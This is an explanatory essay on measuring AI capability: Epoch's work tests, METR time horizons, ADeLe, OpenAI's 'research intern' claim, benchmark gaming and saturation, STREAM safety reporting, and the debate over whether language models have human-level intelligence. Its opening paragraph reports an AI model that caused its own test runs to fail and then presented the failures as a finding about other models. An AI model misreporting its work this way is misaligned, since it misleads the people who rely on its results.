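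Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

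Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Models with similar totals on the index can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164, and the two tied in the October round of Epoch's work. But GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics, the highest score yet recorded, and only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer who needs one of these skills more than the other would learn little from the total.

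A set of 11 tasks is also too small to separate models with similar scores. Suppose the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error for the average gap on similar tasks would be 2.23 × 25/√11, or about 17 points, so a lead of ten points could easily come from the choice of tasks.

Other tests based on professional work cover different jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it calls the model bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and by design excludes industries such as government and real estate. A model's GDPx rank may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do Epoch's work.

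Epoch's average also leaves out some of what models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but it lowers the average. Someone who saw only the 65% could conclude that models cannot take over any of Epoch's work.

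### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in units of human time. People complete a set of tasks while METR records how long they take, and models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the time people need, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles the item response model described earlier, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

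Suppose S has a time horizon of four hours and β is 0.6.

| Time a person needs | S's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

S's horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only 48 minutes. At 99%, the curve puts it at little more than a minute of human work, though an estimate so far from the middle of the curve depends heavily on the curve's shape. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on Substack, notes that METR's 80% horizons are shorter than its 50% ones but have also grown exponentially.

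A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and S might finish them in ten minutes. It doesn't mean that S can do half of all four-hour jobs. Copying out 2,000 addresses takes a person hours but is trivial for a computer, while a short conversation with an angry customer may be too hard for it. The horizon also depends on who set the times. If the testers needed twice as long as experienced staff would, S's horizon would be only two hours when measured in staff time. Romero and colleagues consider the unit more meaningful than most comparisons with people, but point out that METR's human sample is very specific and, like any such sample, biased.

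METR has raised related problems itself. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In its post on the new version, METR wrote that the revision highlighted the importance of defining which distribution of tasks the horizon is meant to cover, and acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were hard enough for the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A horizon of several days estimated from those tasks would therefore have been largely extrapolation.

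The measured pace of progress has also increased. METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

METR published another update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title says that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's account, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical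 arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be a poor guide to performance on work that requires judgment.

### Predicting success on new items with ADeLe

A time horizon gives each task a single difficulty rating, while ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, gives it 18. Each rating is the level of one demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Romero and colleagues, who recalibrated these scales, explain that a language model rates each task using public rubrics. The rating model sees the task's text and scoring rule but not any model's answers, so the ratings don't depend on how models performed.

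The method then builds an ability profile for a model from its results on the rated items. For each demand, it finds the level at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%, much as METR does with time. S might reach level 4 for logic but only 2 for attention. A statistical program trained on the model's past results then uses a new item's ratings on all 18 demands to predict whether the model will succeed. S might be likely to fail an easy deduction hidden in a long loan file, which a single "reasoning" score would not show.

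Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop ADeLe, reported in 2025 that ADeLe correctly predicted success or failure about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model gets 80% of items right, someone who always predicts success will be correct 80% of the time. A user would also want to know ADeLe's accuracy on types of task it hadn't learned from, where prediction is usually harder.

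The ratings can also show what a benchmark demands. If most items in a "reasoning" benchmark were rated low for logic and high for knowledge, its makers would have a reason to change its name or its items. But accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the 18 scales measure what their names suggest. A scale called "logic" could predict failure because items with high logic ratings also tend to be long. Testers could check this by writing items that are long but logically simple.

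### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition is more specific than "human-level", but it is not an operational one.

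| Part of an operational definition | What OpenAI specified |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days |
| Conditions | Human direction, with no limit on how much |
| Scoring | An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded |
| Pass mark | None |
| Comparison with human interns | None |

Without a pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell which result would mean it had missed the goal. A system that completes a three-day task once and a system that completes nine in ten such tasks would both show that they can do this kind of work, but a manager would treat interns with those two records very differently.

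OpenAI's figures for October are more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents working without human intervention completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

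These figures don't refute the label, because an intern may ask for help and the October figures count only unaided successes. They don't establish it either, because they stop at eight hours and the definition extends to days. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. A buyer would want to know whether that intervention was a one-line hint or an hour of repairs.

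OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which also affects the figures. If 40 tasks in 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The time bands are based on estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people doing the tasks.

Part of the rise since March may come from researchers' choices about what to delegate. If they delegated only the two types of work above and agents never improved, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 40% would still increase the overall success rate from 36% to 47%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change. Retesting old and new agents on the same tasks would separate the effect of better models from the effect of better delegation.

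OpenAI could make the label testable with a sentence like this one:

> On a random sample of 100 well-defined tasks that take our researchers one to three days, the system produces work that independent researchers accept at least 70% of the time, with no more than two interventions per task.

The numbers are arbitrary, but readers would know what the label meant. If the company wanted "intern" to imply a comparison with people, it could give human interns some of the same tasks.

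### How selecting for a score weakens it

A score becomes a less reliable measure of ability when people use it to decide which systems to keep. Suppose S's developer trains 20 versions that would all average 90% over many repetitions of the puzzles, and publishes only the best result. With 500 puzzles and a standard error of about 1.3 points, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 92.5% on average. The extra 2.5 points are luck and would probably vanish on new puzzles. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a 2025 study that found companies had tested several variants of a model in ways that fitted them too closely to particular benchmarks.

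Training for a score can do more lasting damage. A developer who keeps every change that raises the puzzle score will keep some that improve reasoning and others that only help S guess what the puzzles' writers wanted. The latter changes raise the score without improving S's work on the bank's loan files, so the score no longer predicts that work as it did before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

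The damage depends on how easily a score can rise without the ability improving. Someone who practises everything in a thorough driving test will probably become a better driver. Likewise, training on a benchmark that covers a bank's work well could make S better at that work, though the bank would still need to check this with files S has not seen.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Zhu cites Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. The link with age doesn't show the cause, because over time models can improve, test items can spread into training data, and developers can train for the test.

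A saturated test can still be valid. For example, a spelling test that every adult passes may measure spelling and identify children who need help. But saturation can hide real differences among the top performers. If two models both score 99% and the remaining 1% of items have faulty answer keys, one model could be much more capable than the other without scoring higher.

### What to disclose when scores guide safety decisions

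Developers also use benchmark scores to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. *STREAM*, a standard for reporting such tests that was written in consultation with 23 experts, is meant to help outsiders avoid both too much caution and too little. It begins with chemical and biological benchmarks, but much of it would apply to other claims.

Its most useful requirement for validity is that a report state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability of concern. For example, a developer might say before testing that a score below 30% on laboratory troubleshooting would rule out serious assistance to a novice, and that a score above 60% would not rule it out. If the model then scored 45%, the developer would have to seek other evidence instead of choosing the more convenient interpretation. Reports should also state the conditions under which the developer would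 consider its conclusions false, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance.

Other requirements concern the score itself:

- the number and type of items, with an example item and response
- how the developer created the grading criteria and checked their quality
- the exact version of the model, and how testers drew out its performance
- which safeguards were active during the test
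- the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.

A model whose safeguards make it refuse dangerous questions may score zero even if it knows the answers. If someone later finds a way around the refusals, the low score will have been falsely reassuring. Reports should also explain changes to a familiar benchmark. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change could mistakenly compare o3's score with scores from the easier version.

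*STREAM* also asks developers to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean and to report how much time they allowed for interpreting them before release. Even a sound test is of little use if developers get the scores too late to interpret them before release.

*STREAM* recommends giving details that could help someone misuse a model to an independent party and including that party's statement in the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such an arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR was free to say so, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

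A report can meet all of these requirements and still describe a poor test, because *STREAM* covers only the quality of the reporting. Predictive validity is especially hard to establish for dangerous abilities, since researchers can't wait for attacks to see whether the scores predicted them. They can instead run uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Participants must work on a safe substitute for the dangerous task, so researchers also need evidence that success on the substitute would predict success on the real task.

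## The argument that AI has reached human-level intelligence

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a much bolder claim than the newspaper's headline about S. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes for language models in general and called the evidence clear. The authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

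1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities have enough breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. Clear cases, such as individual humans, show how much is enough.
2. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of working, or abilities beyond any human's.
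3. Current language models perform strongly across these domains.
4. When people perform like this, we infer that they have general intelligence, because it best explains what they do.
5. No difference between people and language models prevents the same inference.
6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Philosophers call the step from behaviour to intelligence an inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) credits Gilbert Harman with popularising the idea in 1965. It means inferring, from competing hypotheses, the one that would best explain the evidence if true. Someone who sees wet grass infers rain, but should be less confident after learning that the neighbour has a sprinkler.

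### Whether the definition could be false

Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article by the philosophy blog Daily Nous. This is not a serious fault. "Tall" has no exact threshold either, yet nobody calls a man of 150 centimetres tall. Their definition also excludes some things, since they say a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence.

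Chen and colleagues' definition is harder to apply to a system that is better than most experts at some things and worse than a child at others, because it doesn't specify how many weak domains a system may have or how weak it may be in them. Whether a system qualifies also depends on which domains are counted. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, but this ability is not one of Chen and colleagues' five domains.

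Generality and human-level ability are separate properties, so a system could be general and still fall well below human level. Noema's essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program.

The article begins with a different, informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds this hard to reconcile with the article's later remark that requiring a body is anthropocentric. If human tasks set the standard, tasks that require controlling a body may count. The authors could reply that such tasks aren't cognitive, but they would then need a rule for deciding which tasks are.

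The authors refine the concept by considering cases "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", in a passage that a commenter quotes on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). Einstein is an uncontroversial case, but an oracle that answers every question and never acts is a clear case only for people who already believe that intelligence doesn't require goals.

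### The Turing test as an operational definition

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. The test is therefore an operational definition of thinking. Chen and colleagues treat conversation good enough to pass this test as the first of three tiers of evidence.

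UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article). The nearly 500 participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then decided after five minutes, or 15 in a replication, which was the person. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to adopt a particular human character and style.

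| System | Chosen as the human, with persona prompt | Chosen as the human, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

Whether a model passed the Turing test depends on the pass mark. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. By that standard, interrogators must choose the machine as the human at least 30% of the time, and GPT-4.5 passed even without a persona. If passing means that interrogators can't tell the machine from a person, they should choose it about 50% of the time, and GPT-4.5 without a persona fell short.

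A score of 73% doesn't mean GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from people either, because someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The interrogators could detect a difference, but they apparently had the wrong idea of how people write in such chats, and GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than the real people did.

Two of the results suggest the test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can do far more intellectual tasks than ELIZA, yet interrogators judged the two to be human about equally often. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, though instructions about character and style don't improve a model's mathematics or science. Ben Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

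Passing the Turing test shows that a model can seem human in a short chat when told how to behave. This takes considerable skill with language and social conventions, but it is weak evidence of strong performance in the other domains that Chen and colleagues name. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing by arguing that it matters less what intelligence really is than whether we consider a model intelligent. On that view, passing would matter more, but it would still only show how people regard the model.

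### Whether the evidence covers the named tasks

Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, describes the other two tiers. The expert tier consists of gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

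The evidence is strongest in mathematics, and the AI proofs of open problems later in 2026 made it much stronger. It is weaker for practical reasoning. Olympiad problems state everything a solver needs and have answers that a judge can check, whereas practical problems often lack both features. The leading models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees, which shows that expert performance in mathematics doesn't guarantee the same in other work. This failure doesn't show that the models lack general intelligence, since most adults wouldn't meet the standard either.

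The evidence also comes from several systems. GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt produced the best Turing test result, while an enhanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Combining their successes is like combining the successes of different people to get a "human" score of 100% on the ARC puzzles. One commenter on Leiter Reports asks whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" refers to a model, a family of models or a single conversation, and doubts that any such thing exists apart from human branding. That doubt goes too far, since a tester can specify a version and a setup, but the claim in *Nature* would be easier to test if it named one system.

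In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train models to do well on them. They cite a 2025 study of medical benchmarks in which models kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. The study supports their objection because a model that answers correctly without a key input must be getting the answer some other way.

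Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on what models can do, but also on costs and how quickly firms adopt AI. Johnson says that Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of its definition.

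### Whether the inference carries over from people

Chen and colleagues point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they want the same standard for machines. They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including whether a human produced the behaviour. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they would be right to look more closely if they knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. Because we know a machine has a different origin, Maudlin doesn't think it is biased to ask for more evidence about it.

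Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He considers it circular to test language models for thought using the signs by which people recognise it, because engineers build the models to produce those signs.

The formula used earlier to compare explanations of a score shows how much this matters. These probabilities are invented:

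| Evidence | Chance if the source is intelligent | Chance if it isn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person without help talks sensibly for five minutes | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| A program that has learned from human text does the same | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| That program proves a difficult new theorem | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |

Sensible conversation is weak evidence of intelligence in the program, though it is strong evidence in a person, because the program can also produce it by copying. The proof is strong evidence because the program couldn't have copied a proof that didn't exist. The objections from Maudlin and Salvaggio therefore weaken the evidence from conversation much more than the evidence from the proof.

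This causes a further problem for the argument in *Nature*. Although conversation covers many subjects, it is relatively easy to imitate. A new proof is hard to imitate, but it can't distinguish general intelligence from a powerful ability in mathematics because it comes from a single domain. The best evidence would be successes in many domains, each as hard to imitate as a new proof.

Maudlin thinks no output could ever be enough to show intelligence, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output. When another commenter pressed him, he wrote that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe, as Block's table would be. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Inference to the best explanation also requires only that an explanation be better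 than its realistic rivals, and Block's table isn't one of them.

### Whether a known mechanism explains the behaviour away

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind works, and we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. But people designed language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding or intelligence. In his view, establishing general intelligence would require showing that the mechanism can't fully account for what a model does.

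Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, had already examined arguments of this type. They set two conditions for an explanation from a model's mechanism or training to replace one that mentions mental abilities:

- The explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. A description of the neurons that move someone's arm doesn't usually compete with the explanation that she wanted a drink.
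- The explanation from the mechanism must be better. "It predicts the next token" fits every output a model could produce, so it doesn't predict which puzzles the model will solve and which it will fail.

They also point out that predicting a token can itself be a reasoning task. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…", a model may have to draw the conclusion. Calling this prediction doesn't settle whether the model deduces the answer or recalls a famous example. They accept that some explanations do compete with crediting a model with a mental capacity. For example, training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why a model describes experiences of its own, even if it has none.

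Vannacci's requirement is also too strong. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, people wouldn't meet it, but they would still be intelligent. He could answer that people don't need to meet it because the concept of intelligence comes from humans. But that gives no reason to think the requirement is a good one for machines.

The letter is right that we can examine a model in ways we can't examine a person, and evaluators should use that advantage. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such research makes it increasingly hard to believe that models rely only on stored answers or superficial word statistics. It also finds that no single type of mechanism accounts for what models do. This evidence suggests that models are more sophisticated than lookup tables, but it doesn't show that their mechanisms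 amount to general intelligence.

### The authors' answers to other objections

Chen and colleagues also discuss abilities that critics say models lack. In the comments on Daily Nous, some philosophers challenged the answers.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods confidently | People do too, because of false memories and biases | People can often tell which of their answers are doubtful. Testers could check whether models can |
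| Models need far more examples than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | This is true of skill, but Chollet's definition makes the efficiency of learning the measure of intelligence |
| Models have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different | This is testable, but doesn't answer John Searle's argument that a program could give the right answers without understanding them |
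| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence | Intelligence may require feedback from an environment, which Hawking had |

The dispute about goals is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set independent goals, but say that an oracle that answers only when consulted could still be intelligent. Will Conner, who also commented on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals when its situation changes. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing, because in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task.

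Another commenter replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, and that companies avoid building models with goals of their own because they want predictable models. But those subgoals serve a goal somebody else set. Testers could separate the two abilities by giving people and models a vague assignment, such as "find out what is wrong with this clinic's records", and having independent judges score what each one chooses to investigate. The result would show whether a system can decide what matters within an assignment, but not whether intelligence also requires a system to have purposes of its own.

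### An objection to the question

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects more to the question of whether AI has reached human-level intelligence than to the argument that it has. He describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. The question treats them as one thing, a mistake he also finds in the history of intelligence testing. He thinks the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He adds that the term "artificial general intelligence" brings to mind characters such as *Star Trek*'s Commander Data, however an author defines it.

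Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. They could also point out that "healthy" covers a mix of things, yet doctors can still say that some people are healthy. But doctors would hesitate to say that of someone with an Olympic runner's heart and failing kidneys. Magnus's objection is strongest against a yes-or-no verdict on a system whose abilities are similarly uneven, and it doesn't apply to separate claims about each ability.

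### Denials under the same scrutiny

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus think general intelligence requires competence across many environments, reliable generalisation to new problems, and autonomous pursuit of goals. Stating these criteria is better than only denying that AI has reached human-level intelligence, but they don't specify a passing score or report human results. They also object that models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded. People's answers depend on wording too, so a fair test would measure this sensitivity in both models and people.

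They also treat behavioural evidence inconsistently. They argue that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether the processes behind it support general intelligence, citing pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen. Yet they count models' behavioural failures as evidence that those processes are missing, although a failure, like a success, can have several explanations.

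One study they cite shows how behaviour can be informative. Language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But where the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to give a confident verdict. Comparing the ratings alone would have missed this difference.

Some denials that AI has reached human-level intelligence rest on mistakes that people excuse in one another. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models have given this answer even when the story said that the mother had died. One observer called it "pure regurgitation". But many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although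 the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

Some objections demand something that people can't do either. For example, critics say language models can't explain themselves because they can't report the computation behind an answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that people can't observe their brain's mechanism either, and that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants a reason rather than a description of the mechanism.

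People who deny that AI has reached human-level intelligence can also mistake missing information for missing ability. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter writes on his blog that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes leave political or economic reasons out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions lacks that information. Another commenter calls this ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. A fairer test would give models and law graduates the same background on how judges decide, then compare their predictions.

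### Requirements that change after the result

In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Seven months earlier, a commenter on Leiter Reports had written that language models can interpolate between examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. The commenter gave original proofs and the Beatles song "Eleanor Rigby" as examples of extrapolation, and saw no reason to expect either from a language model.

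Someone who holds this view could honestly respond to the proof in three ways. They could accept that AI systems can extrapolate in mathematics but still doubt that they can in music. They could argue that the proof wasn't original in the relevant sense, and explain what would be. Or they could decide that original proofs were a poor test of extrapolation. But if they said instead that real intelligence requires a body, and then chose another requirement after the next success, they would not be measuring anything. Unless they state the construct in advance, so that it determines which results count, no result could show that they were wrong.

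Changing a requirement is reasonable when the test turns out to measure something else. For example, the effect of the persona prompt gave Ben Bergen a good reason to change his mind about the Turing test. For the same reason, a model that fails the test by seeming obviously artificial in conversation may still be highly intelligent.

Supporters can make the same mistake by dropping a requirement after each failure. Chen and colleagues say that bodies, goals and efficient learning are incidental features of humans. They may be right, but they need a principle for separating such features from what intelligence requires. Grzankowski and colleagues use belief to illustrate the difficulty. People usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Whether a system without that discomfort can have beliefs depends on whether the discomfort is part of what belief is or only a human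 habit, and more test scores won't settle that question.

### Three versions of the claim

"AI has human-level intelligence" could mean at least three things, each stronger than the last.

> This model, with this setup, scores at or above the median of a representative sample of adults in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

To support the claim that AI has reached human-level intelligence, testers would have to give one identified system all the tests, under conditions comparable to those for people. They would need new test items, repeated runs, and judges for the creative work who don't know which pieces came from the model.

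> This model handles new tasks in these five domains about as dependably as those adults do.

Testers would also need tasks sampled from real study and work, including some that are long, vague or missing information. They would have to count how often the model and the people fail at these tasks, and show that the first set of scores predicts those results.

> This model has general intelligence, which produces its performance across these domains as it does in people.

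This claim needs a theory of which features are essential to general intelligence, and evidence that the tests measure the same attribute in models as in people. It also needs experiments on the model itself, like those described earlier, to show that its success in all five domains depends on the same mechanisms. A model with a separate mechanism for each domain might still do everything the first two statements describe.
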